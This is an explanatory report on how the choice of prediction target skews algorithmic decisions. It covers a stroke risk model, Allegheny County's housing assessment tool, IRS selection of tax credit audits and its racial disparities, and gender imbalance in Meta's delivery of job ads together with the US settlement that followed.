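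This explanation is an inference, since hospital records omit strokes among people who stayed at home, but it fits the odd predictors better than any medical explanation does. The researchers also point out that health data measure the model's inputs imperfectly, as well as the outcome. A patient with no diagnosis of high blood pressure may have normal blood pressure or may never have had it checked, so a person who avoids doctors can look healthy in both the inputs and the outcome.

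"Moral hazard" in the title is economists' term for using more care because insurance pays for it. A hospital that mistook heavy use of care for high risk would give even more attention to heavy users. It would also test other patients less and find fewer of their strokes, and the next model would learn from those records. The study shows a fault in a research model and does not measure harm to patients.

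### Ranking homeless people for housing

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has far fewer long-term housing units than homeless people who qualify for them. In 2019 it assessed more than 2,000 households and had about 800 units to offer, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). At the time, staff ranked applicants with an interview questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). In August 2020 the county replaced it with the AHA, which calculates a score from 1 to 10 using records the county already holds on health care, courts, jail, child welfare and homeless services.

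*Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2020) explains how the tool's developers chose its target. Ideally, the model would have predicted either the harms that housing prevents or future chronic homelessness. But the county cannot observe homelessness itself, only shelter stays and contacts with outreach workers. Around 85 percent of the people who received no long-term housing did not reappear in the homelessness system within a year. Many had presumably found somewhere to live, but someone who was sleeping in a car or had left the county would look the same in the data. The developers tried several definitions of future homelessness, but the models predicted them less accurately, so they decided against using future homelessness as the target.

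They also considered predicting death, the clearest harm. Only about 1.5 percent of the adults died within a year, too few to train a model on 5,531 assessments, and the developers were uneasy about how anyone would tell a client about such a prediction. They kept deaths for checking the finished tool and trained it on three events in the 12 months after an assessment:

- a psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid, as a sign of undertreated mental illness
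- four or more emergency room visits, as a sign of unmanaged physical illness
- a booking into the county jail, as a sign of involvement with the criminal justice system

A fourth candidate target was the use of services for drug or alcohol problems. It gave the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But people with high scores were not clearly more likely to die than others, and going into treatment is often a good sign. The developers rightly dropped this target, a decision they could not have reached by looking at accuracy alone.

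The original tool gave up to five points for each of the three predictions and sorted people by their totals into ten equal groups. A person near the top on all three got 15 points. Someone who had lived on the street for years but kept away from hospitals and the police could get none. The county's rules partly protected such people by also counting a history of chronic homelessness towards their priority.

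### What the county's records miss

The developers knew that service use could mislead them. They gave the example of people without transport, who may be in worse health than frequent emergency patients but unable to get to the hospital.

The health records also omit care that neither Medicaid nor the county paid for. In 2020 the developers considered this a minor problem, because more than 90 percent of people in the homelessness system either had Medicaid or were uninsured. But when the county retrained the tool, it limited the data for the two health models to people enrolled in Medicaid, because it could not observe the events those models predict for anyone else. This excluded 4,335 of 18,008 assessments, or 24 percent, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' methodology report, *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026).

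Excluding people without Medicaid prevents the model from treating a hospital stay missing from the data as no stay, but it does not help the tool score these people, whose health records are thinner. The department found the Medicaid group very similar to the whole. The proportions of Black and White people are similar, but the number of assessments of people recorded as another race fell from 613 to 99, so the health models learned very little about them.

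The jail data come only from the county's jail, and bookings depend on where police make arrests as well as on what people do. The records also contain no usable measure of domestic or sexual violence. Staff ask every applicant about domestic violence instead, and the county reserves some beds for people escaping it.

Deaths are a better check on the score because they are recorded whether or not a person seeks care. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that people in the top tenth of scores were 2.09 times as likely as everyone else to die within a year, so the score does reflect real danger. But that ratio also implies that about four in five deaths were among people outside the top tenth. The death rate among people with low scores and little service use would be more informative.

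Before the launch, the county hired the consultancy Eticas to review the model. According to *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020), Eticas found no large disadvantage for any racial group, but found that the tool slightly under-protected women and single veterans. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics, Eticas also considered whether the tool might miss people at high risk of homelessness because they stayed out of hospital and jail. It rated this risk as low because it found only small differences by race, gender and veteran status.

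That rating was too reassuring. When the county later tested the tool against records of homelessness, the tool's AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that the tool "was not effectively prioritizing people who were at highest risk of homelessness". Comparing groups could not have revealed this failure, because it affected all of them.

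The county has measured this failure in a tool it used for about five years. Some people presumably stayed homeless as a result, but the published figures do not show how many or what happened to them.

### Comparison with the questionnaire

The VI-SPDAT had serious faults. An interview could take 45 minutes and included questions about self-harm, sharing needles and exchanging sex for money. The answers depended on memory and trust, and many people with a jail record told the interviewer they had never been in jail. The vendor set the weight of each answer and published little about how it did so.

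The table compares the tools by AUC. The county retested the AHA on assessments from 2016 to 2024 of people who had not received housing.

| Event within 12 months | VI-SPDAT | AHA at launch | AHA before the 2025 update, retested | AHA after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Four or more emergency visits | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Jail booking | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
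| Shelter stay or outreach contact | 0.52 | Not reported | 0.54 | 0.68 |

As expected, the AHA did much better than the questionnaire at predicting the three events its developers trained it to predict. The two tools were almost equally poor at predicting homelessness, which neither was then designed to do. The retest figures may be lower partly because the sample was different, but they suggest that the results at launch overstated how well the AHA would predict health crises in later years.

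The developers also simulated who would get 415 beds for single people and youths under each tool. The AHA would have given 239 of them to different people. Black people would have received 203 beds instead of 127, which is closer to their share of those assessed, about half. But the number of beds for chronically homeless people would have fallen from 298 to 242. Among families, Black households would have received 14 fewer places.

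Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) found a different result in records from the system in use. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* covers 6,542 assessments of single Black and White adults between January 2018 and March 2022.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score, before the change (1 to 16) | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Enrolled in a housing programme, before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
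| Average AHA score, after the change (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Enrolled in a housing programme, after | 19.5% | 23.3% |

Under the VI-SPDAT, Black and White clients with the same score were equally likely to enrol, but Black clients tended to get lower scores. The AHA removed the difference in scores, yet Black clients still enrolled at only 84 percent of the White rate, compared with 82 percent before the change.

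Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to eligibility rules, since more of the White clients were chronically homeless, and partly to the separate assessment for people with few records. The pandemic also changed the county's housing programmes at about the same time, so the new tool's effect is hard to isolate. The researchers' failure to find an improvement is more credible because one of them led the AHA's development and two others had worked with the county or advised on the model.

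The racial difference in enrolment was measured, but the 76 extra beds for single Black people were a forecast. Enrolment gives a client access to a case manager and help with housing, but does not guarantee a home. The study did not follow what happened to the clients who missed out.

### People with thin records

A person who has just arrived in the county may have almost no records, so a model can easily underestimate their risk. The county therefore has an alternative assessment, a shorter interview that also produces a score from 1 to 10. The developers built it from old VI-SPDAT interviews, keeping questions whose answers helped predict the AHA's three original events and leaving out many that staff disliked asking.

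Staff must use the alternative if the person's county identification number is less than 90 days old, or if the person has recently moved to the county, has not lived there consistently, or is fleeing domestic violence. The person keeps whichever score is higher. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services estimated that about 5 percent of cases would lack enough data for the main tool. In the sample that Cheng and colleagues studied, staff used the alternative in 18 percent of assessments after the launch.

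The interview gives newcomers a fairer chance, since those with AHA scores of 1 to 3 typically scored higher on it. But White clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to be interviewed (24.5 percent compared with 11.8 percent), largely because the county had less data on White clients. Of those interviewed, 30.0 percent of White clients and 15.4 percent of Black clients enrolled in a programme. There were only 399 interviews, and the difference in enrolment was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for eligibility and other characteristics.

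The interview makes up for missing records, but it still relies heavily on service use. Interviewers ask how many times in the past six months the person has visited an emergency room, travelled by ambulance, stayed in hospital, dealt with the police or spent a night in jail. A useful question is whether the person avoids or delays getting help when sick. But the tool's weights are set to predict recorded events, so a "yes" could lower the score if people who avoid help rarely appear in the hospital data.

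Long-time residents who avoid services may not get the interview. The data-quality check measures how long a person has had a county identification number, not how much information is attached to it, so someone with a ten-year-old number and no recent hospital visits passes. Some staff seem to have noticed the problem, because they recorded low service use as a reason for giving the interview anyway.

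### The system since the 2025 update

In 2020 the county agreed with Eticas that it should rebuild the model every year. It updated the model that November and not again until August 2025. In the current version, half of the score comes from a fourth prediction, whether the person will stay in a shelter or have contact with an outreach team within a year. The department chose this prediction because long-term housing almost eliminates the risk of future homelessness, so people at high risk have a lot to gain. The earlier version mainly predicted who would have a crisis, and the change brings the tool closer to predicting who would benefit from housing.

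The county also changed the training data. Housing may prevent the events that the model predicts, so including people who received it could make similar applicants look low-risk. The department trained the new version only on people who had not received housing, and gave more weight to those who resembled people who had received it. The score now estimates what is likely to happen to someone who stays unhoused.

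Among people scoring 8 to 10, 56 percent later used a shelter or had contact with outreach workers, compared with 41 percent under the previous version. The share who died barely changed, from 4.5 percent to 4.4. In these tests, the new version was much better at finding people who would stay homeless and not noticeably worse at finding those at risk of dying.

But the new target also measures service use, since someone who sleeps in a car or on a friend's sofa may never meet an outreach worker and so may not be recorded as homeless. The update moved men up the ranking because their recorded risk of homelessness over the following year was 38 percent, compared with 26 percent for women. Women's share of single people with the top score fell from 30 to 23 percent, and their share of families scoring 7 or more fell from 83 to 71 percent.

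The Allegheny County Department of Human Services concludes that the update does not substantially shift who gets housing, but this is hard to reconcile with a drop of nearly a quarter in housing for single women. The shift is justified if men are more likely to remain homeless. If women more often stay with relatives or a violent partner to avoid a shelter, the records understate their need. Shelter and outreach data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

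It is also unclear whether the model uses race. The department's Q&A says it does not, but its methodology report, also from January 2026, lists race among the features considered. The published description of the alternative assessment still covers only the three original events. That assessment's AUC for homelessness is 0.55, so people with few records do not get the main benefit of the update.

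The county also developed a model that predicts whether someone entering a shelter will stay for a long time. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* reports that most residents leave within weeks without help, while more than 40 percent of those the model rates at highest risk go on to extended homelessness. Giving housing to people who would soon leave anyway does less to reduce homelessness, so a long expected stay is a useful target for shelter residents, although it cannot identify people who never enter a shelter.

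## Predicted tax errors and who is audited

Tax authorities can check only a small share of the returns they receive, so they try to predict which ones contain errors. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also audits a random sample of returns each year, almost line by line, which reveals errors that its usual methods would miss. Allegheny County, by contrast, could not observe the needs of people who stayed away from its services. Researchers have used the IRS's random audits to work out whom it would select if it predicted a different kind of error.

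### How the IRS selects returns

By March 2023 the IRS had audited 0.29 percent of individual returns for 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* (2023). The IRS conducts most audits by mail. An examiner asks for proof of one or a few items, and the IRS generally disallows those items if it receives no answer by the deadline. In a field audit, an examiner meets the taxpayer and reviews more of the return.

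*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 40 percent of recent individual audits were of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The EITC tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. It is refundable, meaning the government pays out any part of the credit that exceeds the tax a person owes. The amount depends on income and on how many qualifying children live with the claimant for more than half the year.

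About three-quarters of the audits of EITC returns for 2014 came from a programme called the Dependent Database. It flags returns using rules and risk scores, and no examiner reviews the selection.

### Three targets and two returns

Suppose a tax authority has time for one more audit and must choose between two returns. Return A has a 90 percent chance of a $500 error, because the taxpayer may have claimed a credit for a child who does not qualify. Return B has a 40 percent chance of a $20,000 error, because the taxpayer may have hidden business income. That error would consist of $19,000 in unpaid tax and $1,000 from a credit meant for people who earn less.

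| Target | Return A | Return B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any error | 90% | 40% | A |
| Expected credit overclaim | 0.9 × $500 = $450 | 0.4 × $1,000 = $400 | A |
| Expected underreported tax | 0.9 × $500 = $450 | 0.4 × $20,000 = $8,000 | B |

A tax authority could defend any of these targets. Auditing 100 returns like A would find 90 errors worth $45,000 in total, and only 10 people would be audited without an error being found. Auditing 100 returns like B would find $800,000 in errors, but 60 people would be audited without one being found. The ranking in the middle row is the least stable, since B would rank first if its filer had overclaimed more than $1,125 in credit.

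### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate it for about 148 million returns for 2014. They used three clues: first name (F), surname (S) and the small census area where the taxpayer lived (G). Mortgage applications and census data show how common each is among Black people and among others. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(Black | F, S, G) ∝ P(F | Black) × P(S | Black) × P(G | Black) × P(Black)

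The formula assumes that the clues are independent of one another within each racial group, which is not quite true. It also gives only a probability for each person, so Elzayn and colleagues calculated audit rates in two ways. The first method divides each taxpayer between the groups, so someone with a 70 percent chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This mixes the groups and tends to understate the difference between their audit rates. The second method fits a straight line through audit rates at different probabilities and uses its values at 0 and 100 percent. It tends to overstate the difference, because names and addresses also reflect income, and the method attributes their whole effect to race.

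| Method | Black taxpayers audited | Other taxpayers audited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing each taxpayer | 1.24% | 0.43% | 2.9 |
| Straight line | 1.71% | 0.36% | 4.7 |

The true ratio lies between 2.9 and 4.7 if the two biases run in the expected directions. The researchers confirmed that they did in North Carolina by matching taxpayers to voter records, where most voters had stated their race. Based on stated race alone, the difference in audit rates there was 0.84 percentage points, or 1.28 after weighting the sample to resemble the country. Both figures fall inside the national range of 0.81 to 1.34 points. The disparity is therefore measured from real audits, even though race is estimated.

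### The role of the tax credit

The IRS audited 1.44 percent of EITC returns and 0.31 percent of the rest. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, which explains part of the racial disparity in audits, but a larger part comes from different audit rates among claimants. Black claimants were audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. The difference was especially large among unmarried men with dependants, at more than four percentage points.

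Elzayn and colleagues attribute 70 to 73 percent of the overall disparity to these differences among claimants, but other reasonable ways of dividing up the total give shares anywhere from 32 to 83 percent.

Race was not an input to the selection. Black claimants tended to underreport more tax than other claimants, but the researchers found that the IRS also audited them more often than others who had underreported similar amounts, so a simple difference in honesty or accuracy doesn't explain the result.

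### Changing the target

The details of the selection process are confidential, but government documents describe the Dependent Database's purpose as finding people who do not qualify for refundable credits. To test the effect of targeting those credits, the researchers trained two models on EITC returns from the random audits, using largely the same information as the IRS. One predicted overclaimed refundable credits and the other predicted total underreported tax. The researchers then simulated auditing the 1.45 percent of returns with the highest predictions from each model, matching the real audit rate for EITC claimants. For comparison, they also ranked returns by the errors the random audits had found.

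| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Underreporting found per year | Examiner cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

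The first row closely resembles the real audit rates, which were 2.99 percent for Black claimants and 1.04 percent for others. This is the main evidence that the IRS's choice of target contributes to the disparity. The evidence is indirect, but real audit rates also rose much more steeply with predicted credit overclaims than with predicted total underreporting, which supports the same conclusion.

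Predicting overclaimed credits finds different mistakes from predicting underreported tax. Among returns with the largest credit overclaims, 80 percent included a child or other dependant who did not qualify. Among those with the most underreported tax, 86 percent had understated business income. An EITC overclaim could not exceed the credit's maximum, which was $6,143 in 2014, but there is no limit to the income a person can hide. Some of the largest underreporters in the data were people with high incomes who had hidden so much that they appeared to qualify for the EITC, and they were disproportionately not Black.

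Errors about dependants were more common on Black claimants' returns, at 27 percent compared with 16 percent. Elzayn and colleagues suggest the rules are partly responsible. An unmarried person who lives with a partner and helps support the partner's child generally cannot claim that child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

Predicting total underreporting would reverse the disparity. Other claimants would be audited at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants, whereas ranking claimants by actual underreporting would make their rate only about twice as high. The researchers recommend moving towards total underreporting "at least in part", which seems wiser than a complete switch.

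Label choice bias explains only part of the disparity. Perfect predictions of credit overclaims would produce a smaller disparity than the real audits did. One likely reason is that the IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child. These records lacked the father's details for 54 percent of Black claimants' returns with children and 37 percent of other claimants', so they are less reliable for confirming that a Black father is eligible. When the researchers removed six inputs strongly associated with race from their credit model, it found about as much underreporting with a much smaller disparity. The IRS could therefore reduce the disparity somewhat without changing its target.

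### Predicting the chance or the amount of an error

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, found that models predicting the likelihood of an error shift audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers, compared with models predicting its size. This can happen because ranking returns by likelihood alone puts a likely small error above a less likely large one, and a high earner's errors can be very large.

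Reported income can also hide who the high earners are. Black and colleagues found that the largest errors were more concentrated at the top of the income distribution when they grouped people by audit-corrected income rather than the income on the original return. Some people who appear poor in the data a selection model uses are therefore richer people who have understated their income.

The effect on racial disparities is less clear. In an early version of their study, Elzayn and colleagues listed minimising fruitless audits among the policies that tend to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers. Their later analysis found that the effect depends on the type of error. Predicting the chance of underreporting above $100 was worse for Black claimants than predicting the total amount, but for credit overclaims, predicting the chance was better for them.

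### The agency's reasons

The IRS says limited resources forced it to concentrate on simple, cheap audits. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that auditing most returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) takes about $23 of examiners' time, compared with $370 for EITC returns with substantial business income. From 2010 to 2019, the IRS's audit rate fell by 66 percent for people earning more than $5 million and by 57 percent for those earning less than $25,000, according to the Congressional Research Service.

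In the simulation, audits selected using the credit target found about $177 for every dollar of examiner cost, while those selected using total underreporting found $31. An agency with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer the credit target. But a government deciding whether to pay for harder audits should consider the return on the additional money. Switching to total underreporting would cost another $121 million and find another $1.8 billion, or $15 for each extra dollar.

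Even that is probably too favourable. Thomas Hertz, one of the researchers and an IRS employee, told Thomson Reuters that the study's early revenue estimates assumed full research audits of about 18 hours each, whereas most EITC audits take about an hour and a half. The later version adds a higher cost estimate based on full audits, under which the audits would cost $113 million a year with the credit target and $408 million with total underreporting. These costs allow a fairer comparison, because the $4.1 billion includes everything that full audits found. On this basis, switching targets would yield about $6 for each extra dollar spent. That is still a good return, but the amounts are what examiners would assess, before appeals or unpaid bills, and the IRS would need far more staff time.

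The Congressional Research Service cites a Government Accountability Office estimate that the IRS collects about as much per hour from auditing people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit as from auditing people who earn $5 million to $10 million. It also cites research in which audits of high earners brought in more revenue per dollar spent, even though they cost more. Which audits are more productive depends partly on whether revenue is measured per hour or per dollar spent.

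Wanting to avoid fruitless audits is not a reason to prefer the credit target. In the simulation, 89.1 percent of the returns selected using that target contained some underreporting, compared with 90.2 percent of those selected for total underreporting.

The legal argument for focusing audits on the EITC is that Congress requires agencies to measure and reduce improper payments. The EITC has a high rate of them, and checking a claim before paying it is easier than recovering the money later. But Elzayn and colleagues note that the law effectively requires a minimum number of random research audits and does not directly set the number of ordinary EITC audits. Congress also does not require the IRS to prioritize credit overclaims over other underreporting. There is, however, real political pressure. The high EITC audit rate dates from a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration agreed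 to stricter enforcement to preserve the credit's funding.

### What an audit does to the taxpayer

About two-thirds of EITC audits for 2014 took place before the IRS had paid the refund, and the IRS normally holds the refund until the audit ends. The average credit that year was $2,122, a large sum for a low-income family to wait for. Elzayn and colleagues use earlier estimates that a postal audit takes a taxpayer about 30 hours and costs $643, including the value of their time. The disparity means 8 to 13 extra audits for every 1,000 Black taxpayers, which would take them roughly 240 to 400 hours in total. These estimates leave out stress and the cost of a late refund.

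Low-income taxpayers are less likely to respond adequately to IRS letters, so the agency may disallow credits they are entitled to. Failure to respond is more common among Black taxpayers, and it makes an audit cheaper for the IRS. It also makes the results of postal audits a doubtful measure of error, because the records don't distinguish an eligible person who never replied from someone who made a false claim.

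According to the Congressional Research Service, EITC claimants appear less likely to claim the credit in the years after an audit, even if the audit found nothing wrong. The share of this lost support that falls on Black families is unknown, because the disparity study measured audit rates and did not follow people afterwards.

### Changes since 2023

IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel acknowledged the problem in a May 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, which Tax Notes published as *Werfel, Wyden Discuss Fixing Racial Disparities in Audit Rates* (2023). He wrote that initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers "may be audited at higher rates" than one would expect from their share of the population. The agency was considering selecting returns for broader tax issues instead of focusing on EITC overpayments.

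In a second letter that September, Werfel (2023) announced that the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits of the EITC and three other refundable credits in the 2024 fiscal year. The IRS had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was testing two new ways to select EITC returns for audit. Werfel promised to publish the results.

Fewer EITC audits will reduce the number of Black taxpayers audited, but the ratio between the audit rates of Black and other claimants can stay the same. If the IRS halved the 2014 rates, it would audit about 1.5 percent of Black claimants and 0.5 percent of others, so the rate for Black claimants would still be nearly three times as high. The reduction would still narrow the disparity across all taxpayers, because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit.

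GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (April 2024) concluded that the IRS should consider additional performance measures when it reviews its automated selection. FedScoop reported that IRS research had identified outdated models and weak data on where children live and on family relationships as possible sources of bias. In September 2024, a subcommittee advising the Treasury Department wrote that the IRS had changed the timing of its selections. The IRS had previously picked a fixed number of cases, even though people who file early differ from those who file late.

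In May 2025 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed this work in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*. TIGTA confirmed the cut in audits, but the IRS did not yet have results from its efforts to reduce the disparity. Two years after the commissioner's first letter, the IRS had still not defined how it would measure success, and TIGTA recommended that it do so.

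The IRS has since lost much of its capacity for difficult audits. It shed a quarter of its workforce in 2025, according to *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026). Audits brought in $3.5 billion less that fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. In September 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still fell mostly on the highest and lowest earners. Those figures compare audits by income, so they don't show whether the racial disparity has changed.

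The pressure to pursue credit claims may also be growing. The improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent in 2025, or about $28.1 billion, according to *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026). Having fewer examiners gives the IRS more reason to rely on cheap postal audits and makes it harder to adopt total underreporting as a target.

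## Predicted clicks and who sees job advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, predicts how likely each user is to respond to an ad and uses the prediction to decide who sees it. Researchers who bought ads to test the system found that an ad open to everyone can reach far more of one sex than the other. It is much less clear how many people have missed out on a job as a result. Unlike people audited by the IRS, who get a letter, someone who never sees a job ad on Facebook has no way of knowing what they missed.

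### How an ad reaches its audience

An employer that advertises on Facebook chooses an audience, such as all adults in Ohio, then sets a budget and an objective, such as visits to its website. Whenever someone in that audience uses the app, Meta runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the ads:

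total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's images and text. Meta usually also sets the bids and spends the advertiser's budget for them. It does not tell advertisers what it bid or paid for each user.

The prediction target for a job ad is a response, often a click, but the employer wants suitable applicants. Meta has become better at predicting responses. *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a single model now predicts them across all of the company's apps, and that click rates rose by 12 percent. Predicting clicks more accurately does not make a click a better sign that someone is a suitable applicant.

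A small difference between groups can become a large one in the auction. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click, so showing the ad to someone with a 1 percent chance of clicking is worth 1 cent. Suppose also that equal numbers of men and women are online and that quality scores don't affect the auction. For men, the value of the best competing ad is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1.1 cents. The table shows three ways women could see the ad less often.

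| Situation | Predicted click rate, men and women | Value of best competing ad for women | Men who see the ad | Women who see the ad | Women's share of the audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women click less | 1.0% and 0.8% | 0.6 to 1.1 cents | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| Women cost more to reach | 1.0% and 1.0% | 0.8 to 1.3 cents | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| Women click more but cost more | 1.0% and 1.1% | 0.8 to 1.3 cents | 80% | 60% | 43% |

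The employer excluded nobody in any of these cases. In the first, a predicted click rate that is one-fifth lower halves the number of women who see the ad. In the second, competition from other advertisers has the same result, so a researcher who knows only who saw an ad cannot tell which of the two caused the imbalance.

### A science-careers ad in 191 countries

In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker had enough data to look for the cause. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which ran the same Facebook ad in 191 countries. The ad could be shown to any adult. The website first bid up to $0.20 per click in every country, then raised the limit in 29 countries where too few people had seen the ad.

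Men saw the ad about 2.53 million times and women 1.98 million times, or 44 percent of the total. Women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did, so they made up a smaller share of the people reached, about 41 percent as calculated from the study's regression results.

Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, at an average rate of 0.167 percent compared with 0.131 percent, so a lack of interest does not seem to explain why fewer women saw it. Women also did not use Facebook less than men. The number of women reached was unrelated to a country's wealth or to World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality, which counts against the idea that the system had learned local prejudice.

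Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that women cost more to reach because other advertisers, such as shops, compete harder for their attention. Facebook's recommended bids were about 5 cents higher for women on average. At a separate online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men who did so to put something in their basket, which would explain why shops pay more to reach women. The website paid almost the same per click for both sexes, but it also set the same bid limit for both, so it probably lost more of the auctions for women.

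The table combines the study's results by age. The last column is the difference between the bids Facebook recommended for women and men of the same age.

| Age | Women's share of impressions | Men's click rate | Women's click rate | Extra recommended bid for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 47% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 1 cent |
| 25–34 | 43% | 0.13% | 0.15% | 12 cents |
| 35–44 | 41% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 10 cents |
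| 45–54 | 42% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 3 cents |
| 55 and over | 45% | 0.16% | 0.21% | 8 cents |

The price explanation fits people under 45 well, since women's share of impressions was lower in the two age groups where advertising to them cost much more than advertising to men. It fits older people less well, because advertising to women aged 45 to 54 cost only slightly more, but they still saw the ad much less often than men did. The price estimates are imprecise, and Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence suggestive because they could not observe the auctions.

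They also considered whether Facebook was aiming for equal numbers of clicks from each group, which would mean showing the ad to fewer women because women who see it are more likely to click. They rejected this because the number of clicks varied widely between age groups. But the totals for men and women were close, at 3,570 and 3,507, and differences between age groups don't rule out balancing between the sexes. Nothing else suggests that Facebook had such a policy, so price remains the better explanation.

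Similar ads on three other platforms also reached more men than women. Among users whose sex was known, women received 41 percent of the impressions on Google's display network, 44 percent on Twitter and 14 percent on Instagram. On Instagram, women were less likely than men to click, and each click from a woman cost nearly twice as much, so both causes may have contributed. The Twitter results fit the price explanation less well, because the website paid about 59 cents per thousand impressions for women and 71 cents for men. However, Twitter charged for responses, so the lower figure could simply mean that women responded less often.

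### When the content of the ad changes

Competition from other advertisers probably caused the imbalance in the science-careers test, where the ad stayed the same. Predictions about who will like an ad can also cause an imbalance. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this by running pairs of ads on Facebook. If two ads run with the same audience and budget, a difference in who sees them has to come from the platform's response to their content. An ad's content and budget both significantly affected who saw it, even when the chosen audience was highly inclusive. Budget could matter because a small one runs out after buying only the cheapest impressions.

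An ad for nurses may reach more women because more women are qualified nurses. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested for this by pairing ads for jobs with similar requirements, such as delivery drivers for Domino's (pizza) and Instacart (groceries). If one ad reaches mainly men and the other mainly women, qualifications cannot be the reason. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) summarises their finding as evidence that a platform's optimisation can reproduce gender differences between occupations whatever audience the advertiser chooses.

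This method controls for ability to do the job but not for interest in it. Women might be more interested in one delivery company than the other, perhaps because they already use it, and a click model's predictions would reflect that difference.

The campaign group Global Witness took real job ads from the recruitment site Indeed and paid to run them on Facebook with gender-neutral images and wording. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with the lawyer Berty Bannor, describes the results. Facebook showed ads for electricians and mechanics mainly to men, and ads for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women. Tests in the Netherlands and France had similar results.

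### The US settlement

The main legal action in the United States concerned housing. In June 2022 the government sued Meta for discrimination in housing ads, and the two sides settled within a week. The Justice Department alleged in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that Meta's algorithms relied partly on legally protected characteristics when choosing who received the ads. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). It later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

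VRS adjusts bids without changing the predicted click rate. Once an ad is running, Meta compares the people who have seen it with everyone eligible to see it. If one group is getting too few impressions, the system raises or lowers the bids for particular users to correct the balance. It does this without using an individual's recorded sex or race. To measure the balance by race, Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, much as researchers did with tax returns.

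The measure of imbalance, called variance, is

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If women make up 50 percent of the eligible audience and receive 44 percent of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.06 + 0.06), or 6 percent. The settlement required the variance by sex to be within 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and within 5 percent for 84.5 percent of them. For race, the required shares were lower, at 81 and 61 percent. An ad with the same imbalance as the science-careers campaign would be within the 10 percent limit.

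A person's weight in the eligible share depends on how many ads of any kind they saw in the previous 30 days. Heavy users therefore count for more than people who rarely log in, so the fairness standard partly reflects who uses Facebook most.

Imana and colleagues identify other weaknesses in the terms. The formula counts impressions, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect balance. The formula also gives every ad equal weight. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of impressions, so a company could meet the 81 percent requirement for race by correcting only the smaller ads, leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta has used this loophole.

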